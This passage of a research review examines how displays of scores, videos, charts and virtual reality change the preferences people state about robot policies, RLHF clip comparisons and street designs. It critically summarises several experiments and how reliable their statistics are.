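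The next step is to find each policy's two nearest neighbours in both spaces and check whether they match. Two measures summarise the answer. Continuity falls when policies with similar scores behave differently. Trustworthiness, despite its name, has nothing to do with whether anyone should trust the robot. It falls when policies that behave alike have different scores. The formula for continuity is

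continuity = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] × Σ (behaviour rank − k)

In this formula, N is the number of policies and k is the number of neighbours (2), not the exchange rate. The sum covers each policy's score neighbours that are not its behaviour neighbours. A behaviour rank of 1 means the most similar policy. With ten policies, a score neighbour that ranks eighth in behaviour adds 6 to the sum and lowers continuity by about 0.05. Trustworthiness uses the same formula with the two spaces swapped. Both measures equal 1 if the neighbours always match, and would be about 0.5 if scores and behaviour were unrelated.

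| Environment | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| Left-Right Deep Sea Treasure | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Smooth Deep Sea Treasure | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MO-HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MO-Hopper | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the Left-Right version, similar scores are almost no evidence that two policies behave alike. The encoder doesn't cause this, because the results were similar, at 0.57 and 0.50, when the researchers measured behaviour by counting moves left, right and down instead.

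The last two environments are simulated robots. MO-HalfCheetah is a running robot that trades speed against energy use, and MO-Hopper is a one-legged robot that trades off forward progress, jump height and energy use. In these environments, policies with similar scores usually behaved similarly. Mone and colleagues designed the Left-Right version so that policies with similar scores would behave differently, so the robots are a better guide to how often this might happen in practice, although there are only two of them.

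### Two ways of hopping

High averages can hide a few large exceptions, and the user may be choosing between those policies. The researchers therefore ordered the policies along the front, each followed by its nearest remaining neighbour, and plotted how much each consecutive pair differed in score and in behaviour. Pairs with similar scores but very different behaviour are worth watching on video.

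In HalfCheetah, even the pair picked out for inspection looked much the same. The Hopper videos showed clear differences. Policy 50 lunged forward with large torso movements, while policy 51, its neighbour by score, stayed more upright and moved more smoothly. In another pair, policy 83 made aggressive jumps and often lost its balance, while policy 84 moved more cautiously.

The paper describes policies 50 and 51 twice, and the descriptions differ. According to the appendix, policy 50 keeps its body straight and rarely bends its leg, while policy 51 bends its leg constantly. Both descriptions may be accurate, but policy 50 would probably seem reckless to someone who read only the first and stiff to someone who read only the appendix.

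The choice of encoder also affects which pairs of policies are worth watching. Simpler encoders scored similarly on trustworthiness and continuity, but the distances they gave for particular pairs were unstable. Averaging 50 rollouts can hide a rare behaviour, as a value vector hides a rare failure.

The study had no user experiment. The researchers watched videos of five runs of each policy themselves, and nobody was asked to choose between policies first from scores and then from video. They showed that video can reveal differences that the scores leave out, but not that users would notice or care about them.

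Three of the same researchers had found a larger mismatch in an earlier study of simulated driving. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, trained 12 policies to drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. To summarise each policy's behaviour, they used HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks out the situations where the choice of action matters most. It gives each situation s an importance

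I(s) = (expected score of the best action) − (expected score of the worst action)

and they kept the five most important situations for each policy. They then grouped the policies once by score and once by these five situations. In most comparisons, the two groupings agreed about as often as chance would predict. This may overstate the mismatch, since five snapshots are a crude description of how a car drives, and Mone and colleagues consider the method very sensitive to design choices.

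The videos are easier to interpret. Three fast policies had similar scores, but two overtook freely while the third always stayed far behind the car in front. Osika and colleagues say such caution when overtaking can be dangerous on a real road, but many viewers would surely see it as the safer way to drive. The same video could therefore lead two users to opposite preferences. The collision scores wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because all 12 policies avoided collisions effectively. This study had no participants either, and Osika and colleagues call user studies a critical next step.

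### When the scores leave out an objective

Mone and colleagues imagine that the submarine is in a conflict zone and must not enter the waters on the left. The designer didn't know about this restriction or overlooked it, so it isn't among the objectives. A user who picks a policy that goes left from the table, then one that goes right after watching the video, has a good reason to change their answer. Description invariance requires the same choice only when both descriptions convey the same relevant facts, and the table omitted one.

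A learner that knows only the listed objectives will still misread the change. Return to robots A (12 deliveries, 2 near misses) and B (9 deliveries, 1 near miss), and a user whose exchange rate k is 2 deliveries per near miss. From the table, A is worth one delivery more to them than B. Suppose the video shows that A blocks wheelchair ramps, and that this bothers the user as much as losing two deliveries. The difference is now

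3 − 2 − 2 = −1

so they choose B. The learner, which has no term for blocked ramps, can explain a difference of −1 only by setting k to 4. If B were the robot that blocked ramps, the same user would seem to have a k of 0. Their real exchange rate is 2 throughout.

The error is far worse when the scores are close. For P and Q, the difference in worth according to the learner is

0.1 − 0.01k

A user with k = 2 is almost indifferent between P and Q when shown only the table. If they see P cross the playground, they may choose Q just to keep robots out of it. A learner that treats answers as strict constraints would then wrongly conclude that k is above 10. A learner that uses the choice model from the start of this report, with m = 1, would infer k = 110 from a user who picked Q only 73% of the time, which means the user would give up 110 deliveries to prevent one near miss.

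Pairs of policies that score almost the same are poor evidence about exchange rates between objectives, but they are useful for detecting missing objectives. If a user strongly and repeatedly prefers one policy in such a pair, the user must be responding to something outside the value vector. The designer can ask what it is and add it as an objective.

That may be difficult. Mone and colleagues point out that designers may not know in advance that a style of movement matters, and may struggle to turn it into a reward even when they do. Power-system planners face a similar problem. *Computing Necessary Conditions for Near-Optimality in Capacity Expansion Planning Problems* (2021) notes that multi-objective methods generally assume that all objectives are known and can be modeled, and so leave out any that aren't. One response is to have a computer search for plans that score almost as well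 as the best one and let a person choose among them. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) explains that this person may prefer one plan for reasons that are hard to express mathematically, such as political support. For robots, this would mean keeping some policies slightly short of the Pareto front, which risks bringing back the decoys that hiding dominated policies removes.

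### When the video shows something that shouldn't count

Users can also respond to features that they would agree are irrelevant. Policy 51's smoother movement matters if the robot is carrying soup but probably not if it is carrying bricks. A viewer might still prefer it for carrying bricks because it looks more competent. The robot's colour, the quality of the animation or the weather on the day of filming might also influence the viewer, though none of these is part of the policy.

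A video can also draw attention to something the scores already include. MO-Hopper's objectives penalise energy use, so a user who sees policy 50's large movements and marks it down for wasting energy is counting energy use twice.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, tried to work out which movements contribute to which scores for simulated robots, including HalfCheetah. They cut recordings of a policy into short pieces, grouped similar pieces, and trained new policies on the recordings with one group removed at a time. When speed and energy had equal weight, removing a group of short, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Removing one group of longer, faster strides instead lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%.

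But removing a second group of long, fast strides raised speed by 24%. How a movement looks is evidently an unreliable guide to its effect on the scores, even for researchers who can see both. TREX had no human participants, so it is unclear whether explanations like these would stop users from counting the same drawback twice.

To find out why a video changed someone's answer, a designer could add the suspected cause to the table. If people who read "crosses a school playground" beside P's scores also switch to Q, the video probably changed answers by giving people that information. To test the effect of appearance, the designer could swap the two robots' colours and see whether the preference follows the colour or the policy. It is also useful to ask users whether a feature should count, though someone may say that smoothness is irrelevant and still choose the smoother robot.

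### What people understand from a summary

Several experiments have tested how well people understand a policy from different displays. They don't measure stated tradeoffs, but they are relevant because a user who misunderstands a policy may choose one they don't want.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared charts with animated clips. Their 116 participants answered questions about a team of rescue robots, such as which robots had to cooperate to remove an obstacle. Both displays showed the most likely sequence of events. The chart listed the tasks each robot completed, with a row for each robot and a column for each stage of the mission, and the animation showed the events on a map. Each participant answered two questions with each display, and participants averaged 1.8 correct answers with the chart and 0.9 with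 the animation.

The reported statistical test appears to treat all 464 answers as independent, although each person gave four. This exaggerates the precision, but the gap is so large that the error hardly matters. A more serious limitation is that the chart lists exactly the information people needed to answer the questions. If they had been asked which robot passed too close to the victim, the animation might have worked much better than the chart.

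Participants didn't seem to notice how much worse they did with the animation. They rated the chart as more complete, but their ratings did not differ significantly for understanding, satisfaction, level of detail, usefulness for answering, reliability or trust. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked watching the robots move. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a smaller follow-up with 20 participants, found that a new kind of summary also improved people's answers compared with a diagram of each robot's behaviour, while most ratings stayed about the same. A designer who asks users which display is clearer could therefore choose the one that misleads them more.

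Another experiment asked people to identify a policy's priorities. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated cars to prioritize speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane differently, and trained Pacman agents with different goals. Some participants watched short videos of each policy. Others saw still images from the same moments, with bars showing the policy's expected reward of each kind. For each pair of goals, participants said which one the policy prioritized, or that it favored neither.

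The bars led to more correct answers in both games. The difference was large for a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People answered correctly 26% of the time when they saw videos of its most important moments and 55% of the time when they saw stills of those moments with bars. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Yet in the driving game, people who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied than people who watched videos.

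This comparison favours the bars, which show the answer almost directly. It also changed two things at once, since the group that saw the bars saw no video. But it suggests that people who choose a car from a video because it "cares most about speed" may often be wrong about its priorities. The researchers never asked participants which car they would want, so we can't tell whether the bars would have changed their choices.

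*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) reports an experiment that separated understanding from preference by assigning participants their preferences. The 99 participants each received a price for every unit of a delivery robot's travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, such as $1 per second of travel. They saw the robot's proposed route on a map, along with its scores, and judged whether it was the best available at those prices. Half of them also read how the route compared with up to three alternatives. For example, they might read that another route was five minutes shorter but would have 0.4 more collisions on average.

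The comparisons multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). When the proposed route was not the best, a typical participant judged it correctly about 44% of the time without the comparisons and 75% with them, according to the fitted model. Because the prices were fixed, this difference can't come from a change in anyone's exchange rate.

In an ordinary preference study, the same mistakes would look like preferences. Someone told that one near miss cancels out two deliveries should choose A over B. If they mistakenly choose B, a learner that takes the answer at face value will estimate k at above 3. An experiment on display formats could guard against this by first testing each format with fixed weights, then asking people for their own choices. If two groups did equally well in the first part but chose differently in the second, misunderstanding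 would be an unlikely cause. The drawback is that people who have just spent ten minutes calculating totals may keep doing so in the second part, and so answer differently than they would have without the test.

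## Scores shown beside the clips that raters compare

A team partly based at the University of Texas at Austin also fixed people's values in advance, as in the delivery-robot experiment with set prices, but studied a different part of the display. The team taught raters how many points each event in a small game added or subtracted, then asked them to compare pairs of clips, with or without a score beside each clip. The raters' choices shifted towards agreement with whichever score they saw.

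The team was studying reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system infers the reward from raters' comparisons. The system's choice model has to include an assumption about what raters look at when they judge a clip.

### Two ways to judge three moves of a van

In the game, a delivery van moves one cell at a time across a grid. It loses 1 point for moving onto white road and 2 for moving onto brick. A coin adds 1 point, which at best offsets the loss from the move, and a roadblock subtracts 1. The van gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the run.

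Most clips lasted only three moves. Suppose the van starts on a white road, six moves from its destination. In one clip it drives three cells towards the destination. In the other it drives three cells the opposite way and picks up a coin in the last cell.

The partial return of a clip is the total of the points earned during it, which is −3 for the first clip and −2 for the second. The regret of a clip is the amount by which it has lowered the best total the van could reach:

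regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from where the clip ends)

From the start, the van could have finished with 45 points, since five moves cost 1 each and the sixth earns 50.

| | Towards the destination | Away, to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Best total from where the clip ends | 48 | 42 |
| Best possible final score | 45 | 40 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

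The van that drove away has to make six extra moves, and the coin makes up for only one of them. The coin clip is better by 1 point when scored by partial return, but the direct clip is better by 5 when scored by regret. Two raters can agree on the value of every move and coin and still choose different clips, because one judges what the van has collected and the other judges its decisions.

The choice model from the start of this report works with either partial return or regret. With m = 1, a rater who judges by partial return picks the direct clip with probability 0.27, and one who judges by regret picks it with probability 0.99.

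A learner that makes the wrong assumption about how raters choose between clips can badly misjudge the exchange rate between two outcomes. For example, two clips might each contain three moves on white road, with a coin in only one of them. If a rater picks the direct clip, which has no coin, a learner that counts only the events inside the clips has to conclude that coins are bad.

Clips of delivery robots could cause the same confusion. A clip might end with a robot speeding towards a crowded crossing, before any near miss. A rater who marks the robot down is expressing a concern about near misses, but a learner that counts events can't attribute the choice to near misses because the clip contains none.

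### Choices move towards the displayed score

For the display experiment, the researchers recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone first drove the van on practice maps, with both its score and its regret (labelled "opportunity cost") on the screen. Each rater then judged 35 to 50 pairs of clips by answering "Which shows better behavior?" After the researchers removed people who misunderstood the game, 39 raters remained who saw the partial return of each clip, 43 who saw the regret and 42 who saw neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers.

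Raters' choices matched the predictions of partial return 48.6% of the time when they saw no score and 75.3% of the time when they saw partial return. For regret, the match rose from 55.9% without a score to 75.8% with regret shown. Both differences were significant (p < 0.01).

Each group's choices fitted the formula it had seen. The researchers argue that this was not simply because the scores helped raters understand the game. They say that the quiz had already removed people with a poor grasp of it, and that a better understanding should have made one group's choices fit both formulas best.

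The size of the shift is less certain than it looks from the p-values. The tests treated every answer as independent, although each rater gave dozens. The groups also judged different mixtures of pairs. Pairs in which one clip ended early, because the van had reached its destination or hit a sheep, made up 46% of those collected from the partial-return group and 41% from the regret group, but only 21% from the group without scores. A clip that earns 50 points is an easy choice under partial return, so raters without scores may have matched that formula less often partly because they saw fewer easy pairs. The researchers also lost the record of how many people they had excluded, so no one can check whether more raters were excluded under one display than another.

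Next, the researchers gave each group's choices to a learner that assumed the matching formula and inferred a reward from them. They counted a van that followed this reward as near-optimal if its performance was more than 90% of the way from random driving to perfect driving. Choices made with a score on the screen generally led to near-optimal vans more often, although for partial return the advantage disappeared with the largest training sets.

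The mixture of pairs matters even more here. If every clip has three moves, adding 2 points to the value of a move raises both totals by 6 and changes no choice. A learner that assumes partial return therefore can't determine whether driving loses or earns points, and a van that earns points by driving can keep earning them without arriving. The researchers collected pairs of unequal length because these help determine the value of a move. The proportion of such pairs in the group without scores was less than half that in the partial-return group, so some of the improvement in the learned reward may have come from the pairs and not from the display.

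### The weight on what happens after the clip

The researchers held the taught reward fixed, so the display didn't need to change what anyone thought a coin was worth. It could change how much weight raters gave to the van's prospects after the clip. This can be written as

worth of a clip = partial return + w × (best total from its end − best total from its start)

With w = 0, the rater judges clips by partial return, and with w = 1, by regret. In the example, the direct clip is worth −3 + 3w and the coin clip −2 − 3w, so the rater switches from the coin route to the direct route when w rises above 1/6. The points for moves and coins don't change with w.

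The researchers' plots of the choices fit this description. The van's prospects influenced raters' choices separately from the points it had collected when raters saw no score, but this influence was much weaker when they saw partial return. Less choice noise alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because a rater who only answered more carefully would keep the same w.

The two displays probably worked in different ways. A rater can find the partial return by counting up three moves, so printing it adds little information. It mostly directs attention or hints at what the researchers want, as an unusual choice of unit might. To find the regret, a rater has to work out the best route from both ends of the clip, and the researchers had designed the map to make that route hard to recognise. Showing the regret therefore also gave raters the result of a calculation that many of them would have got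 wrong.

Either formula is a reasonable reading of "Which shows better behavior?", so the display probably changed how people interpreted the question.

### Teaching a rule and rewording the question

In practice, nobody can show the true regret beside a clip, because raters are asked to compare clips in order to discover the reward. The researchers therefore also tried training raters to apply a formula and, separately, changing only the wording of the question. The table compares these two methods with the display, giving the share of choices that matched each formula without and with the intervention.

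| Intervention | Raters per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the formula | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the formula, then use a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the training experiment, raters learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which gives the same ranking as regret when two clips start in the same place. They practised on pairs of clips with feedback, then judged 50 pairs without it. All three groups judged the same pairs, which removes the problem with mixtures. Both rises were significant, but regret rose by only 7 points, compared with 22 for partial return. One reason is that raters without training already tended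 to judge the van's decisions, so regret had less room to rise.

The researchers asked the trained raters which path had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score, rather than which path they preferred. This is closer to arithmetic than to a question about preferences. Afterwards, raters said how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return. Yet the two groups followed their rules about equally often, so raters can follow a rule that they agree with only some of the time.

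Training the raters on regret improved the rewards the learner inferred, but with partial return the learned rewards were often poor, even though the raters had followed the formula. The researchers attributed this to the same problem of unequal lengths, since only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. When they added 50 artificial pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, with answers calculated from the formula, the partial-return learner did better with every group's choices.

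To test whether the training carried over, the researchers taught more raters with the van game and then tested them on a game about a spaceship trying to reach Earth, which had different point values. Raters who had learned partial return continued to use it. Those who had learned regret made choices that matched it no more often than untrained raters did. They also reported more difficulty concentrating, averaging 2.4 out of 7 compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. The researchers suspect that learning both a second game and a demanding calculation tired them. The learned rewards improved in both groups, even though the regret group's choices had not measurably changed. With only ten raters in each group, that improvement could be due to chance.

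Rewording the question had the weakest effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return, and the match with that formula rose by about 10 points (p < 0.05). They asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret, and the choices barely changed. The learned rewards again improved with both wordings. The researchers had to discard 33 of the 60 participants, mostly because even this simple game was hard to understand, and could not find a tenth suitable rater for one group.

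A last version added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a van could sensibly enter a tunnel and still come out further from its destination. Regret, as defined here, measures the quality of the decision, while the change in expected return also counts where the van ended up. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to encourage raters to count luck, but it significantly moved their choices towards regret. Neither of the intended shifts was significant. Designers who reword a question therefore need to test how raters interpret it.

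### A displayed total already contains an exchange rate

A learner must assume some formula for how raters turn their values into answers. If raters use a different one, the learner will learn the wrong reward even from honest and careful answers. Designers usually respond by looking for a more realistic formula. The researchers instead propose changing the interface so that raters' answers fit the formula the learner already uses. They add that even a perfect model of human choice might be less convenient for the learner than a simpler one. They say they aim to influence only how raters turn their values into answers, not the values themselves.

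This argument is persuasive when the original question is vague. If a designer wants to know which decisions are good, asking "Which path do you prefer?" leaves raters to guess what is meant, and asking a clearer question doesn't manipulate them. The researchers also suggest collecting answers under more than one formula, since each can reveal something different. In their lottery example, the learner can infer from partial return that winning is better than losing, and from regret that buying the ticket was a mistake.

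A displayed total is harder to defend when the user's tradeoff is unknown. In the van game, the researchers could calculate correct scores because they had set the value of every event. To print a total beside robots A and B, a designer has to assume a value for the exchange rate k before asking the user for it. A scores higher if k = 2 (12 − 4 = 8, against 9 − 2 = 7 for B), but B scores higher if k = 4 (5, against 4 for A).

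Suppose the user's own exchange rate is 4. Without any totals, and with m = 1, they pick A 27% of the time, from which a learner would correctly infer that k is 4. Now suppose that totals appear, and that in half of their answers the user simply picks the higher one. This is an invented figure, but it shows how the error would arise:

| Exchange rate the designer assumed | Total for A | Total for B | User picks A | Learner's estimate of k |
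|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 63% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 13% | 4.9 |

In the second row, the same user seems to care twice as much about near misses as in the first. In the first row, the learner mostly reproduced the designer's guess. In the second, the guess was right, but the totals made the user more consistent, and the learner wrongly treated this as a stronger dislike of near misses.

The van experiment did not test how readily raters would follow a mistaken score, because every score on the screen was correct. Showing one group scores calculated from the wrong point values would have helped to test this. If those raters had followed the scores despite what they had learned about the game, they would have been taking their answers from the display. If they had ignored the scores, the experiment would be better evidence that raters use a score to apply a judgement they already accept.

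The designer could avoid assuming a value of k by printing deliveries and near misses separately. The user could then see both sides of the tradeoff and decide how to weigh them, though this raises the same questions about units and ranges as any row of numbers. Printing only one of the two would probably shift attention towards it.

### When raters prefer the lower score

Raters don't always follow a score shown with a clip. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with an engineer's guess at the reward and learns a correction from raters' choices. In a test with people, five volunteers compared animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip's total reward appeared above it as a "soft reference", and the instructions encouraged the volunteers to avoid ties.

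The researchers show a comparison in which the raters' judgement did not match the two scores. They report that most raters in such comparisons preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement that earns a high reward can still look clumsy or indirect.

This case shows that a printed score doesn't always decide which clip raters prefer, but it is weak evidence about how much the score influenced them. Cao and colleagues do not report how often raters went against the score, and they had no group that judged the clips without it. For example, 70% of raters might have preferred the lower-scoring clip in some pair, when 90% would have preferred it with the scores hidden. The score would then have changed many answers without changing the majority. Their method performed better, but that result isn't evidence about the score's influence because it compared two learning methods, not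 two displays.

The window raters also had less reason to trust the score than the van raters, who had learned what every point stood for and passed a quiz on it. The window raters received a description of the task and a short practice round, and could see for themselves whether a movement looked awkward. They may have disliked indirect movement because they were judging the quality of decisions, which regret measures but a clip's total reward leaves out. Or they may have cared about grace, which the reward did not measure. In either case the learner would misinterpret their choices, because it assumed, as many such methods do, that raters choose by the total reward within the clip.

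Cao and colleagues intended the score as a tiebreaker for pairs that raters found hard to judge, but answers on these pairs are often the most informative about a tradeoff. With A and B, the users most likely to rely on the score are those whose k is close to 3. Because raters are also told to avoid ties, those who can't decide could end up recording a confident preference that reflects the formula behind the score.

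### Details that make answers more consistent

A designer can also help raters by pointing out particular features of a clip instead of showing a total score. For *FARPLS* (2024), Lyu, Das and colleagues first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving drink cans from a table into bins. Many had trouble deciding what should count. One person at first thought it essential that the robot not knock a can over, because it might not be able to pick the can up again. After seeing the robot pick up a fallen can, he gave collisions a lower priority. His preference depended on what he believed the robot could do, which he was still learning as he answered.

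The researchers then built an interface that adds two main kinds of help to the usual pair of videos. Buttons jump to important moments, such as a collision or the point where the robot lets go of the can. Charts show how a robot's behaviour compares with the rest of the recordings. For each video, the system picks the feature that is furthest from average, measured in standard deviations:

distance from average = |value − mean| / standard deviation

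If a robot's path is of ordinary length but it uses an unusual amount of power, for example, the chart shows its power use.

Forty-two people took part in the experiment, half with this interface and half with plain videos and a progress bar. Everyone judged 105 different pairs, plus 10 repeated ones. People with the new interface gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the others (p = 0.005). They also took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds compared with 1,350. They found it easier to settle on criteria, but were not significantly more confident in their answers and did not find the task significantly more or less demanding.

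If each rater had a fixed favourite in every pair and sometimes slipped at random, these figures would correspond to a slip in about 12% of answers with plain videos and 6% with the new interface. The gain in consistency is worth having because slips at these rates can greatly impair learning. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, a robot arm trained with a standard method for learning from preferences succeeded in pressing a button only 16% of the time when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 2% of the time when 15% were wrong.

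Still, Lyu and colleagues measured consistency, time and opinions, not tradeoffs. They did not compare which robots the two groups preferred or how much weight each group gave to speed, safety or power use, and they did not train a reward model on the answers. The results could have been the same even if one group favoured fast robots and the other favoured gentle ones.

There is some reason to expect the charts to change the tradeoffs people state. When the researchers asked the 21 people with plain videos which of 11 features they had overlooked, 18 named power use, 14 the force of contact and 8 the orientation of the can or gripper. Nobody named collisions. The charts gave people information about power use and contact force, which can't be seen in a video, and mainly drew attention to visible features such as orientation. People who used the new interface said they often gave the less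 obvious features a low priority, and one said he would consider power use only when the robots were similar on features such as collisions and smoothness. Even a feature used only as a tiebreaker can affect a choice, which it couldn't do if the person had never noticed it.

The repeated pairs would be a poor way to detect such a change. The system charts a value because it is unusual, not because it is important, so one pair may come with a chart of power use and the next with a chart of path length. A rater who always went by the chart would prioritize different features from pair to pair. But a repeated pair comes with the same chart as before, so this rater would repeat every answer and look perfectly consistent, despite having no stable exchange rate between power and path length.

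Unlike the plain interface, this one also showed very different robots early on so that people could form their criteria, and it commented on their consistency, praising those who repeated an answer and advising the others to rest and pay attention. Either of these differences could have contributed to the result. The researchers could also have compared the two groups' choices, since both groups judged pairs drawn from the same 30 recordings. Each group gave only about five answers per pair, so the researchers would have had to pool the pairs and estimate a weight for each feature.

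### More preferences from each comparison

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reported better policies from comparing whole groups of clips, hid the system's predicted rewards so that they would not influence the raters. Its interface arranges all the clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviours close together. The rater selects two groups, watches the clips in each and says which group comes closer to the goal. Grey lines suggest comparisons where the system's predictions are uncertain, and coloured lines show past comparisons and which side the rater preferred.

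Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used both this screen and an ordinary one that showed one pair at a time. They provided 86.7% more preferences in the same time when comparing groups. This figure is easy to misread because one decision about two groups counts as several preferences. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, the system records eight pairs, using every clip at least once. But the rater has made only one judgement and may not have compared any of those particular pairs.

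Errors were slightly less common with groups, at 10.8% of preferences compared with 12.8%. The researchers could count errors because they had told raters what to prefer. The simulated robot, a single hopping leg, should above all move to the right, and raters should consider its height only if two clips were roughly tied on that. Because these instructions fixed the tradeoff in advance, the experiment measured how quickly and accurately raters could apply someone else's priorities. It didn't test whether the display would have changed their own.

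If raters did use their own priorities, recording a group decision as many separate preferences could distort them. Suppose a rater prefers a group of eight fast delivery robots to a group of eight slow ones, although one of the fast robots nearly hits somebody. The system will record eight preferences, including one for the clip with the near miss over a clip of a slow, safe robot. The rater may have liked the fast group in spite of the near miss, but a learner would treat that pair as evidence that the rater accepts a near miss in exchange for speed, and would lower its estimate of k.

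The researchers' simulations also suggest that the number of preferences is a poor measure of how much a learner can gain from them. In one simulation, the system chose all the groups to be compared, and this produced worse policies than the same number of preferences between ordinary pairs. Simulated raters did better when they picked their own groups, spread evenly from bad behaviour to good, than when the system chose the groups. But the simulation used the true reward to pick the raters' groups, and a person still working out their priorities wouldn't have that.

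## One street policy as text, animation and virtual reality

In the groupwise experiment, raters applied priorities that the researchers had given them. In *Virtual Immersive Reality for Stated Preference Travel Behaviour Experiments*, Farooq, Cherchi and Sobhani (2018) instead asked 42 university students in Montréal and Toronto for their own preference, three times for the same street. The students compared two ways of running a real crossing outside a Montréal metro station. In one, people drive the cars and pedestrians wait for a signal. In the other, there is no signal, and autonomous vehicles stop for anyone who steps onto the crossing.

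| Format, in the order students met them | What students did | Preferred the autonomous crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Read a description on paper | 50% |
| Animation | Watched both crossings, several times over | Under 40% |
| Virtual reality | Put on a headset and walked across both, over ten trials | 70% |

Women changed their answers most. About 30% of them preferred the autonomous crossing after reading the text or watching the animation, and about 70% did after walking through it in virtual reality. The sample had only 18 women, so this is a net change of about seven people, but it accounts for most of the overall rise in support between text and virtual reality.

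Farooq and colleagues suggest that the animation added no realism and gave students a worse impression of autonomous vehicles, and that virtual reality gave them something close to the real experience. If so, the students' last answer is the best informed, and a planner should trust the 70%.

### Other explanations for the change

The fall between text and animation is a net change of about five students and may be due to chance. Even if only five students switched, all in the same direction, the p-value would be 0.06, and any switches in the other direction would weaken the evidence further. The rise between animation and virtual reality involves about 13 students and is much harder to attribute to chance, but the headset is only one possible cause.

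Every student saw the formats in the same order, so they had already considered the question twice when they put on the headset. An unfamiliar idea like a crossing without signals may become more acceptable with thought, whatever the format. Some students may also have guessed that researchers who had built a virtual street hoped it would change their minds. If half the students had started with virtual reality, the researchers could have checked for both effects.

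Virtual reality also taught the students things the description may not have conveyed. At the signalised crossing, they had to wait for the light or step out into traffic with a car every four seconds on average. They could not run, and if they misjudged a gap, the researchers told them there had been an accident. At the other crossing, the vehicles stopped for them. After ten trials, a student had good reason to think the autonomous crossing was quicker and safer. The trials would have changed what the student knew, and a written report of them might have had much the same effect.

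The information was also one-sided, because the researchers had programmed the vehicles to keep a safe distance. A real vehicle that failed to stop once in a thousand crossings would probably look just as reliable over ten trials, for the same reason that five clips of a robot usually miss a rare near crash. Participants in the laboratory also faced no risk of being hit by a car.

Farooq and colleagues conclude that virtual reality improved students' understanding and made their preferences more consistent. They report no test of understanding, and each student gave only one preference per format, so consistency could not be checked across repeated answers. They rely instead on a choice model based on facts such as age, sex and city, which fitted the virtual reality answers better. On a scale where 0 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.35 for virtual reality and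 0.13 for text. But a 70–30 split is easier to predict than an even one. A model based only on the 70% figure would already score 0.12, and the virtual reality model also used an extra variable. When the researchers estimated the formats together, the factor for how consistently people answer (m in the earlier choice model) was 1.16 for text and animation and 1 for virtual reality, which suggests that answers were slightly less consistent in virtual reality.

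Most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to interpret. In the virtual reality model, being a man who mainly cycled multiplied the odds of choosing the autonomous crossing by more than 300,000. Models produce numbers like this when everyone in a tiny group gives the same answer, and only about five students mainly cycled. More believably, students who had used a headset before were more likely to choose the autonomous crossing in virtual reality. The researchers suggest that these students were more comfortable and took in more of the scene. If so, the equipment affected some answers for reasons unrelated to the street.

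The experiment also could not show which tradeoff had changed, because the two crossings differed at once in who drove, whether there was a signal and who had priority. A student who switched may have come to trust autonomous vehicles or may just have disliked waiting for the light.

### Tall trees in words and on the street

Choice experiments, a form of the conjoint analysis that market researchers use, vary each attribute from question to question, so they can separate attributes that Farooq's two crossings combined. If one attribute is a price, dividing another attribute's weight by the weight on price gives people's willingness to pay for that other attribute.

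Mokas, Lizin and colleagues (2021), in *Can immersive virtual reality increase respondents’ certainty in discrete choice experiments?*, also avoided the problem of order, because they randomly assigned each of 180 people in Belgium to a single format. One group read about the options, another watched 18-second videos, and the third explored the street with a headset. Everyone answered 12 questions about the same imaginary Flemish street. Each question offered two planting schemes, paid for by a tax of €5 to €50 a month, or no change. Their willingness to pay per month was:

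| Improvement | Text | Video | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tall trees instead of a few low ones | €3.70 | €6.55 | €9.90 |
| A few tall trees instead of a few low ones | €2.64 | €7.07 | €7.39 |
| Many low trees instead of a few | €10.69 | €6.51 | €5.57 |
| Many planters instead of a few | €1.38 | €3.25 | €3.35 |
| Greenery on both sides instead of one | €12.70 | €11.45 | €15.87 |

People who read the options would pay about €7 more for many low trees than for many tall ones, while people who viewed them in headsets would pay about €4 more for the tall ones. The survey format could therefore change which trees a council plants.

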